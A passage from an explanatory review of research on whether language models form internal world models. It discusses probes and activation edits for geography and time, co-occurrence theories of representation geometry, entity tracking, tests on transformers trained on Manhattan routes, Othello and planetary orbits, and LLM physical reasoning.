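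They also switched off neurons that track location and searched Wikipedia for the predictions that worsened most. In a passage describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, switching off one of these neurons raised the model's loss on the word "Europe" by 1.97, making the word about seven times less probable. Switching off another neuron most affected predictions of the climate codes of tropical towns. These are the most affected passages in a large sample, so they show that the neurons have some geographical role but not how much the model relies on them.

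Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested the representation of location more directly. They gave GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the name of a city followed by "is located in the country of". They adjusted the city's activations halfway through the network, in 80 small steps, to move a probe's reading closer to the city's true location. Accuracy rose by only 0.18 percentage points. When they moved the reading away instead, accuracy fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

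The large fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because damaging almost anything a model relies on can ruin its answer. Chen and colleagues think the gain was tiny because the model already had nearly all the spatial information it could use. That is plausible, but both results could also occur if the model did not use the map and the damaging edits disturbed something else.

A better test is to give a city a specific false location, as researchers did with discs in Othello. Chen and colleagues tried this with Tokyo, changing its activations so that the probe placed it in Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the predicted country. The prediction also came from a separate classifier fitted to the last layer, not from the model's next word. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content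 in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, nevertheless treats the study as an example of the right kind of test, because it varies how closely the internal structure matches real geography and checks whether performance changes accordingly.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest intervention study since then, though it concerns time more than place. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. The curve closes into a loop for weekdays and months but stays open for ages and letters of the alphabet.

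They then moved the activations from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most probable answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words together were sometimes more probable than any one of the expected answers. Across the four tasks, the curved route kept the model's outputs about 2.8 times closer to its normal range of answers.

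Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, specifying a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations lay much closer to the curve than to the straight line for weekdays, months and letters, though the match was looser for ages.

This is good evidence that the order of the days and months shapes the output, but weaker evidence about how the model works out an answer, because the edits were in layer 28 of 32, where the output is largely determined. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar limitation. It found directions in the activations that correspond to relations such as "left of" and "above", and adding them changed where a model said an object was. But it added them at the last token before the answer, which may have made the word "left" more likely without changing the object's position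 in any internal representation of the scene.

### How word statistics produce a circle

The loop of months needs no calendar inside the network. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it from how often words occur near one another. For words *i* and *j*, they define

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

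where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words close together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their separate frequencies. *M*ᵢⱼ is zero if the words meet as often as chance would produce and positive if they meet more often. Word2vec, a much simpler method than a transformer, gives each word one fixed vector, and in effect builds those vectors from the strongest patterns in this table of numbers.

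The crucial observation is a symmetry in how often pairs of months appear together in Wikipedia. Relative to chance, this frequency depends almost entirely on the interval between the two months, so March and April appear together about as often as September and October.

To see what follows, suppose that *M* is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation, so that it is 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 for months two apart and 0.016 for months six apart. These numbers are invented, but the real ones also fall roughly exponentially. Now give each month *m* the value cos(30° × *m*), which makes one wave around the year, and multiply this list of values by the table. The two months at a distance *d* from month *m* contribute

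*M*(*d*) × [cos 30°(*m* + *d*) + cos 30°(*m* − *d*)] = 2*M*(*d*) × cos(30°*d*) × cos(30°*m*)

Each contribution is the original wave multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on the month, so their sum is the same wave, 1.98 times as large. A pattern that a table like this only rescales is called an eigenvector, and the scaling factor is called its eigenvalue and measures the pattern's strength. The same argument works for the sine wave and for waves that repeat several times a year.

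| Pattern over the twelve months | Strength | Number of patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same value for every month | 2.95 | 1 |
| One wave a year | 1.98 | 2 (sine and cosine) |
| Two waves a year | 0.98 | 2 |
| Three waves a year | 0.61 | 2 |
| Four waves a year | 0.42 | 2 |
| Five waves a year | 0.36 | 2 |
| Six waves a year | 0.33 | 1 |

The constant pattern doesn't distinguish one month from another. The strongest patterns that do are the sine and cosine with one wave a year, and together they give each month the coordinates

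0.575 × (cos 30°*m*, sin 30°*m*)

These are twelve equally spaced points on a circle, with January opposite July. The faster waves add ripples in further dimensions.

Years don't form a cycle, so the same mathematics gives them an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found this curve both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The curve in the word vectors has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that the symmetry breaks down.

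Places vary in two dimensions, so the curve becomes a sheet. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence falls as the distance between two states' centres grows. Under that assumption, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the country, and similar patterns appear in the word vectors and in Gemma. In Gemma, they had to set aside the strongest pattern, which reflected whether a state's name takes two tokens, as "New York" does.

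This also explains why linear probes succeed. Adding waves can approximate a straight line, so a probe can reconstruct latitude or a date from a modest number of them. Under this theory, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/*r* for dates and 1/√*r* for maps, where *r* is the number of waves the probe can use. Gurnee and Tegmark's results are what one would expect from a model that had learned these statistics.

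Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extended the theory to categories. If words closer together in a family tree of concepts occur together more often, the strongest patterns should separate plants from animals, and the next strongest should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in word vectors and in Gemma. However, the theory strictly applies only to fixed word vectors, whereas a transformer also adapts to context. A transformer can use the rest of the sentence to distinguish the month "May" from the verb "may", while Karkada and colleagues had to leave May out when they computed the main directions of the word vectors.

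### Only word statistics, or the world's structure?

Patterns of word use may explain these results without a world model. Towns in the same country share a language, a currency and a set of politicians, so their names occur among similar words, and a probe can turn that similarity into coordinates. *World Properties without World Models* found that a place's location also correlates with its name's similarity to words that don't describe location. Names of places further east tend to have vectors that resemble those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while names of places further west tend to have vectors that resemble those of American universities' names.

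In the same study, averaged word vectors predicted the coordinates of Gurnee and Tegmark's places with an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79, compared with about 0.89 for Llama-2 7B on the same places. The entry vectors predicted historical figures' year of death as well as Llama-2 did. Llama-2 was more precise about places, with a median error of about 760 kilometres, compared with 2,450 for the entry vectors. But the entry vectors had an advantage, because a language model has to identify the place or person from the name alone.

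On the other reading, the model learns the structure of the world through word statistics. Writers mention skiing near "December" more often than near "August" because of the weather in the countries where most of them live. Karkada and colleagues reset the co-occurrences between months to chance level, as if writers mentioned two months together only by accident. The circle of months survived in the right order, because the use of thousands of other words also varies with the season. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to restore the circle, but adding number words such as "one" and "seventeen" was not. The season is a hidden cause of many word statistics, so the vectors still encode it when the co-occurrences between months, the most obvious evidence, are missing.

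The second reading is right about the origin of the map. A model trained only on text can learn about geography only from statistics of text, so tracing its map to those statistics can't by itself show that the map is fake. The deflationary reading is right about the evidence, because a probe would succeed either way. The remaining dispute is over whether the model has a single representation of position that it can use for many purposes, or many associations that happen to match the map.

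A transformer trained on artificial data can form such a map without associations of this kind. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) replaced 5,075 real cities with code numbers, which carry no information about currency, spelling or politicians, and trained small transformers on statements such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769". The statements covered seven tasks, including distances, angles and areas, and never gave a city's coordinates. A model trained on all seven tasks still arranged the cities in a recognisable world map, visible even without a probe.

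The map was less unified than it looked. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and trained the model further on one task that included them. If all seven tasks used one map, learning the new cities' locations from distances should have helped with the other six. But after training on distances, the model could use Atlantis only for distances. Training on angles, however, improved performance on all the other tasks.

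In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) used almost the same setup to test whether a better map makes a better model. They pretrained 278 transformers that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. They taught each one a new task, finding the angle between two lines that connect pairs of cities. The training examples used either only cities in the Americas or only cities elsewhere, and the test mixed the two.

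The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%, and loss explained only 17% of that variation. The internal map mattered far more. In a separate version of the experiment, giving a model the true coordinates of each city as extra activations raised accuracy from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. Copying the internal representation of a good model into two poor ones raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. Training a poor model to imitate the good one's predictions had no such effect.

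These results are the clearest experimental case for distinguishing lower loss from a better world model, since models that predicted almost equally well had very different maps. They also show that a correct map can cause better generalisation. However, the transformers were tiny and trained only on geometry. Repeating the copying experiment in two Pythia models suggests that representations matter in ordinary language models too, but the questions used there combined two facts and did not involve maps.

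### Experiments that could decide between the readings

*World Properties without World Models* proposes testing places whose location conflicts with the words that usually surround them. French Guiana would be a good case because it borders Brazil but uses French and the euro and belongs to the European Union. If a probe fitted to other places puts it too close to France, its position in the model probably comes from the vocabulary it shares with France.

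Another test would be to make small changes in wording. "A village 50 kilometres north of Lyon" and "a village 500 kilometres north of Lyon" contain almost the same words, so averaged word vectors barely distinguish them. A model with a usable map should place the second village near the Belgian border and predict different weather and beer there. Because the village is unnamed, the model could not get the answer from associations with its name.

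An intervention could go further than Chen and colleagues did by checking several consequences of a single edit. If moving the model's representation of Tokyo to the position of Buenos Aires changed its answers about the city's time zone, seasons, neighbours and flight times together, all of those answers would have to depend on one representation of position. If only its answer about the country changed, the probe would probably have found a feature for the country.

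Researchers could also alter the training text. Karkada and colleagues removed direct evidence about months, but only from the statistics used to build word vectors. Training a transformer on text in which no sentence mentions more than one place would show how much its representation of geography depends on direct comparisons between places. This would be expensive for a large model but feasible for one the size of Gemma 2 2B.

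### Objects in a story

A model can store Tokyo's position in its weights because that position is a fixed fact. The location of Anna's marble exists only in the story, so the model has to infer it from the text. Word statistics help much less with this, because the same words in a different order can put the marble in a different room.

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) first looked for such changing states in models pretrained on ordinary text. They probed two models, BART and T5, on instructions for pouring and draining beakers of coloured liquid and on transcripts of text adventures. The probes recovered much of what was true at each point, such as which beakers were empty. Editing the activations changed what the models wrote next, so the states affected their output as well as being decodable. Li, Nye and Andreas describe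 these internal models as approximate and error-prone. BART and T5 were also trained to restore damaged text, rather than purely to predict the next token.

Later work weakened the result. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that Kim and Schuster found in 2023 that most of the probes' accuracy came from trivial cases. If nothing has happened to a beaker since the first sentence, for example, a probe can succeed just by finding that sentence, so only objects that have changed can be used to test whether a model tracks anything.

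*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* separates two skills that such tracking requires. After each sentence, a reader has to decide which facts to update and which to keep. The reader also has to connect objects to the people holding them. If Anna is holding a cup when she goes to the bedroom, the cup moves too, even if the sentence mentions only Anna.

A language model might answer correctly without keeping such a running record. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compares two possibilities, using stories in which objects move between boxes. The model might update the contents of every box as it reads, or it might wait until a question mentions one box and then use attention to gather the relevant sentences. A probe at the end of the story should recover the contents of all the boxes in the first case, but only those of the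 box in the question in the second. Because each box holds at most three of 100 possible objects, a probe that always answered "not in this box" would be right at least 97% of the time, so the study also scores the probe on just the objects that the story mentions.

The second strategy would suit a transformer's attention, but the word "model" would fit it less well, because the network would never contain a complete scene. It would work out the location of Anna's marble only when something in the text depended on it. Editing the activations earlier in the story might then have no effect, even if the network always answers correctly.

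Whatever the method, small models can now track entities reliably. Earlier work had found robust tracking only in large models trained heavily on computer code. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* used more natural stories and found the ability in models with fewer than a billion parameters. The largest models it tested were more accurate than people. It also used invented words and out-of-place objects to check whether the models were just guessing from what is usually found where. Both people and models made more mistakes as the situations became more complicated.

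## Tests on street maps and planetary orbits

A language model can place a city accurately on an internal map and still give contradictory answers about it. Probes and interventions mostly examine one representation at a time, so they are poorly suited to testing whether what a model has learned is consistent and still works in new situations. Two studies led by Keyon Vafa at Harvard tested this using the models' outputs. The first checked whether a model's predictions are consistent with a single map, and the second checked whether a model relies on what it has learned when researchers train it on a new task.

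### Two requirements for a consistent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street networks. Their tests rest on a 1950s theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode. When such a world is described with as few states as possible, two sequences of moves lead to the same state if and only if the same continuations are legal after both.

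Suppose a two-way street runs west to east through four junctions, numbered 1 to 4, and is closed at both ends. A taxi starts at junction 1 and moves one junction east (E) or west (W) at a time. The routes E and EEW both end at junction 2, so a model of the street must allow the same continuations after both, a requirement Vafa and colleagues call compression.

The routes E and EE end at different junctions, 2 and 3, so some continuation must be possible after one route but not the other. Vafa and colleagues call this distinction. No single move separates the routes, because the taxi can go either way from both junctions. The two-move continuation EE does separate them, because it is possible from junction 2 but would take the taxi past the end of the street from junction 3.

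The usual test checks whether a model's most probable next move is legal, and it can miss both kinds of failure. For example, a model could predict E at the start and afterwards always predict that the taxi will turn back. Turning back is always legal on a two-way street, so the model gets a perfect score while tracking only the last move. It predicts W after E but E after EEW, although the taxi is at junction 2 both times. It also makes identical predictions after E and EE, although the taxi is at different junctions.

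Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole map if it identifies every legal move exactly after every possible sequence. But checking single moves is not enough if the model makes even rare mistakes, because it may still have recovered almost nothing. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random can make an illegal move only when some column is full, and 99.3% of possible boards have no full column.

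A trained network gives every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if each of its moves has a probability above 1%. To measure compression, they take two routes to the same junction and generate 30 continuations after one route. The network passes only if it also allows every move in all 30 after the other route. To measure distinction, they take routes to two different junctions and look at the continuations that separate them, meaning those allowed after one route but not the other. Recall is the share of separating continuations on the real map that also separate the junctions in the network's predictions. Precision is the share of the network's separating continuations that are correct on the real map.

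### Manhattan from lists of directions

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each training text gave codes for the origin and destination, followed by compass directions such as N or SW. The first of three training sets contained the shortest route between each pair of points. The second contained the routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks.

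| Training routes | Training tokens | Top next move legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 120 million | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.7 billion | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks did very well by ordinary standards. A probe could read the taxi's current junction from their activations more than 90% of the time. Of the routes the first network planned between new pairs of points, 97% were the shortest possible. But the two networks trained on shortest routes failed both new tests. The network trained on random walks distinguished junctions almost perfectly but failed half the compression tests. It would have scored 100% on compression if the tests had used continuations of only one move.

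The random-walk network had far more training data than the first network, but the amount of data alone doesn't explain its advantage. The traffic network had 14 times as much data and 17 times as many parameters as the first network, yet scored about the same.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their program puts the junctions in their true places and adds a street whenever a route needs one, using real streets where it can. The map drawn from the 6,400 routes was a tangle, with streets labelled north-west that head east and streets that would have to pass over others. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

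Detours made the networks' routes less reliable. As each network generated a route, the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal moves, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid when the researchers chose the replacements at random.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
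| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes usually couldn't recover when about one move in ten was changed, whereas a driver with a map of Manhattan can recover from a closed road. The network's training data contained no wrong turns, so it was never trained to predict what comes after one.

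### Does varied data produce a better model?

Vafa and colleagues got even clearer results when they tested the two versions of Othello-GPT, the small transformer that learned the game from lists of moves. The version trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and 0.65 and 0.27 for distinction. Replacing 10% of the championship version's moves with other legal ones cut its share of valid games from 100% to 5%, while the version trained on random games still completed 97% of its games validly.

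These scores suggest that a network's training data needs to include situations that skilled players and sensible drivers avoid. Championship games contain no evidence about whether a move is illegal or just bad, because good players avoid both. This makes the test somewhat unfair. A network that predicts experts well should give a terrible legal move a probability below 1%, which the test then treats as a prediction that the move is illegal. This objection applies less to the detour results, in which the network itself went on to make illegal moves.

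The amount of data is a more serious problem for the Othello comparison, which used about 180 times as many random games as championship games. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* provides a better-matched comparison in chess. Against an opponent that played random legal moves, a network trained on 10 million random games eventually made an illegal move in 67% of games, compared with 11% for one trained on 16 million human games. When the networks were trained on half a million games each, the rates were 95% for random games and 82% for high-quality ones. Real games were better training data in both comparisons, even though the opponent's random moves led to positions unlike those in human play.

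A possible reason is that human games concentrate probability on a few good moves. If a network spreads its probability evenly over 30 legal moves, each gets about 3%, and a small error can make an illegal move the most probable one. Another result in the same study fits this explanation: when the researchers trained a network on the human positions to spread its probability over all the legal moves, the share of games with an illegal move rose from 11% to 91%. The legality of the top choice therefore depends on how concentrated the predictions are as well as on how well the network represents the board.

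Varied data helped in Manhattan, but the chess results show that random data isn't better in general. Changing what the network predicts seems to matter less than changing the data. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* repeated the shortest-routes experiment with networks trained to predict up to eight moves ahead. The best version raised compression only from 0.11 to 0.14, and the share of routes that survived a 1% detour rate only from 69% to 73%.

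### A good map, and a network that loses its place

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found a proper map in the random-walk network's activations, although the tangled drawing of Manhattan suggests it had none. The researchers averaged the activations for each junction and used these averages to identify the taxi's position on new rides. For 99.6% of junctions, the identification was correct at least 90% of the time. Given a junction and a legal move, another probe identified the correct next junction 89% of the time, even for junctions it was not fitted to.

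The network also uses this map. In one experiment, Beckmann and colleagues waited until the taxi was one move from its destination, then edited the network's activations to represent the taxi at a different junction next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network's next move was the correct one from the new position. The network never made that move without the edit, and made it in 8% of cases when they used the representation of a random junction instead.

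A separate part of the activations represents the direction of the destination. With this part removed, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of long rides that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%. Making legal moves and finding a route to the destination are therefore separate abilities in this network.

The network fails mainly because it sometimes misidentifies the taxi's current junction. It represents more than 4,500 junctions in about 244 dimensions, so their representations overlap. If the signal for the correct junction weakens, another junction's representation can become stronger and favour a move that is illegal at the taxi's actual location. Most of these errors are harmless because junctions with the same legal moves have similar representations. The network can also often recover by using its record of recent positions.

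The signal is weakest late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, which rarely happens in training. Training rides typically start nine moves from their destination, but the rides used to make the tangled drawing had to cover a median of 32. When Beckmann and colleagues generated similar rides, 57% of the illegal moves occurred at positions at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go, though only 5.4% of all positions were of this kind. The network's errors were therefore not random, which may also explain why random errors didn't reproduce the tangle.

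Failed compression tests had a similar cause. In 94 failures that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the network's activations correctly represented both routes as ending at the same junction. The errors came later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the two routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

The test is also very strict, because all 2,400 predictions (30 continuations of 80 moves each) have to pass. If errors are independent, a network that fails on one prediction in 3,500 will fail the whole test about half the time, which is how often the random-walk network failed.

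Continually strengthening the correct position in the network's activations raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate under severe detours from 63% to 72%. Some of the network's failures therefore occur because it loses track of its position, but many remained after the edit.

Vafa and colleagues' criticism is much better supported for the other two networks. Averaged activations reliably identified only 13% of junctions in the network trained on shortest routes and 17% in the traffic network. The probe for the next junction was right 24% of the time in the shortest-routes network and 12% in the traffic network. Vafa and colleagues' own probes had read the current position from both networks with over 90% accuracy, so the networks do encode position, but apparently not as one consistent pattern for each junction. The compression and detour scores correctly ranked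 the random-walk network above the other two, but they could not show that its remaining failures had a different cause.

### The inductive bias probe

A person who knows a city can use that knowledge for more than giving directions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to extrapolate in one way instead of another when the data allow both. If a network has learned a map, it should use that map to extrapolate from one place to another when it learns something new.

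On the street with four junctions, the researchers would give each junction a random label, such as 0 for junctions 1 and 3 and 1 for junctions 2 and 4. They would fine-tune the network on a few routes with their labels, then have it predict labels for other routes. If the network extrapolates based on the junction where a route ends, it will give E and EEW the same label, whatever that label is. The researchers would repeat this with many random labellings. One score measures how consistently routes to the same place get the same label, and another measures how readily routes to different places get different ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the predictions carry no information about the place.

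Vafa and colleagues used 100 sets of 100 labelled examples. On a street with five positions, a transformer whose top predictions were always legal scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for separating different ones. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory forward from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than the 0.71 and 0.84 of a transformer without pretraining.

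The networks also tended to give the same label to different states with the same legal moves, such as junctions 2 and 3 on the street. A network that does this can still contain a detailed map, as Beckmann and colleagues found in the random-walk network.

The low Othello scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The test gives each board an arbitrary label, so two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have different labels as two boards with nothing in common. A network that represents the board square by square will extrapolate from a board to similar ones, which lowers its score on the test. Pretraining helped a great deal on less artificial tasks, so some of what the transformer had learned about the board did carry over. After fine-tuning to identify which player has more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from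 scratch.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits accurately as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force that also applies to many other problems. In the same study's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's law.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and gave each interval its own token. The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an *R*² above 0.9999.

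In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future motion depends on its position and velocity relative to the sun and on the masses involved. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of these quantities. The network often made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in similar states, so it was not using these quantities to extrapolate.

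They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as training data, its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment with about 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to summarise the network's predictions. It found a different formula in each of five samples, including

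*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

These formulas are better evidence that the network lacks Newton's law than that it contains any other law. The program has to return some formula, so when the predictions are poor, it fits their errors, which differ from sample to sample. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples were sufficient for a system that already had the right variables.

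The network's task was harder because it had to find those variables in a list of coordinates, and the planet's mass can't be worked out from its orbit. A planet twice as heavy experiences twice the force but follows the same orbit, as long as it is much lighter than its sun. Without the mass, nobody can calculate the force. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by adding two labelled points from every test orbit to the training data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be worked out from the bodies' movements. The formula for that network's forces was *m*₁/*e*^*r*, which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong, so the missing mass can't be the whole explanation.

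### When a transformer computes forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Each of the 7,000 intervals starts training with its own random vector, so the network has to learn from data which intervals are next to each other. After 20 billion tokens it had learned this only roughly, since a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an *R*² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can't calculate distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on the square of the distance.

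Using fewer intervals helps, because each one then appears more often in training. In experiments with simple waves, doubling the number of intervals required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good internal map. A more direct solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues showed that this was because small errors add up as the network continues from its own predictions, until the planet crashes into the sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with errors. With the best noise level, numerical coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every training set size they tried.

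With these changes, the network predicted orbits accurately but still did not learn Newton's law. The last change limited how many past positions the network could use. The table shows how well a linear probe could read two kinds of quantity from the activations.

| Past positions available | Force (*R*²) | Shape and orientation of the ellipse (*R*²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
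| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represents the force almost perfectly when given two positions. Given 100, it represents the ellipse instead and can predict the next position by continuing the curve.

Two positions are enough because Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration, which is the rate at which its velocity changes. One position isn't enough, since it doesn't show which way the planet is moving or how fast. A second position supplies the velocity, and the force supplies the change in velocity. If **r** is the position and **a** the acceleration, then for a short interval Δ

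**r**(*t* + Δ) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ) + Δ²**a**

The first two terms continue the last movement in a straight line, and the third bends the path towards the sun. The acceleration depends only on the current position, so positions before the last two add no information.

For example, suppose a planet is in a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's gravity produces an acceleration of 1 at that distance. With Δ = 0.2, it was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity changes the first coordinate by −0.2² × 1 = −0.04, so the formula predicts (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

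This calculation requires the strength of the sun's gravity, which was the same in all of Liu and colleagues' orbits. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the sun's mass varied between systems by up to a factor of ten, so the network would need at least a third position to work out how strongly the sun pulls. Using the same strength in every orbit also makes the force easier to represent, because the force then depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives as input. The result therefore shows that a transformer can learn to compute forces when researchers simplify the setting and choose the right context length in advance, but not that the network would pass the inductive bias probe.

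A network that fits ellipses is still modeling the world, since an ellipse exactly describes how one planet moves around a fixed sun. Fitting ellipses also gave more accurate predictions in these experiments, probably because it averages over many positions. With noise of 0.1 in each coordinate, the straight-line estimate has a typical error of 0.22, more than five times the effect of gravity in the example, so it is sensible to fit a curve to 100 noisy points instead.

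The two models would make different predictions if the situation changed. If a second star passed by, the planet would leave its ellipse, but the law of force would still apply to each star. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would generalise much better to situations far from its training data. If every orbit in the training data is an ellipse, training on ordinary prediction does not favour computing forces over fitting ellipses.

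### What these networks show about language models

The small transformers trained on shortest routes show that nearly perfect prediction doesn't require a coherent map, and the one trained on random walks shows that bizarre errors don't prove that a map is missing. Both points apply to large language models, so neither low loss nor a list of mistakes can settle whether a language model has a world model.

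The small networks provide much less evidence about how often large language models fail. The orbit network received only coordinates, so it would have had to discover the law of gravity from them. A language model's training text states Newton's law many times, with explanations and worked examples, so the model instead needs to recognise when the law applies. Ordinary text also uses the same facts for many purposes, whereas the taxi networks had only one task.

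In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues tested some large models directly, using puzzles about three people in three seats. Two lists of clues that leave the same seating arrangements possible should be compatible with the same further clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its judgements of further clues were fully consistent in only 21% of cases. The other models scored between 8% and 53%.

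Like the Manhattan test, this test magnifies small error rates, because a model fails if it judges even one of five pairs inconsistently. A model that judged each clue correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, would also score about 21%. GPT-4's result therefore shows that it reasons unreliably about possible arrangements, but not that it has no representation of them.

The 2025 study gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments, together with the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining forces. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Yet anyone who tried an inverse-square law could have calculated the missing values, because in the study's sample prompt, multiplying each of the two forces shown by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212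 both times.

All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they failed to apply a law they had learned. This failure is more like the random-walk network's than the orbit network's. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released much stronger models since.

The text used to train language models resembles championship games and shortest routes more than random walks, because people mostly write about sensible actions with ordinary results. It also contains accidents, jokes and fiction, which supply some less predictable sequences of events. Tests that put familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements are therefore more informative than tests with typical scenes, just as a forced detour showed more about the taxi networks than thousands of ordinary routes did.

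## How current models handle physical situations

Yann LeCun, a critic of language models, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in early 2022 that a machine trained on text, even a future "GPT 5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, because no text explains this. ChatGPT came out ten months later, and it and its successors answer correctly when asked what happens to the object.

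But one correct answer proves little, because newer models could have learned it from the interview, which includes a description of what happens to the object, or from the many online arguments about it. "It moves too" is also an easy guess. A better test changes the situation so that the familiar answer is wrong, for example by replacing the object with a marble, which would roll and lag behind the table.

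The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus collected questions that GPT-2 got wrong, including one about trophies on a table. In *My Bet*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried them on a later version of GPT-3, along with similar questions to check that OpenAI hadn't given the model the answers, and argued that larger models would fix such mistakes. Marcus offered to bet that he could find plenty of failures in physical reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Both could be right, because people can keep finding new mistakes even if models no longer make any of the known ones.

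*Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) reused a 2004 psychology experiment about how an object's form, use and history determine what people call it and what they think it is for. It found evidence that GPT-4 represented these causal links, but none that GPT-3 did.

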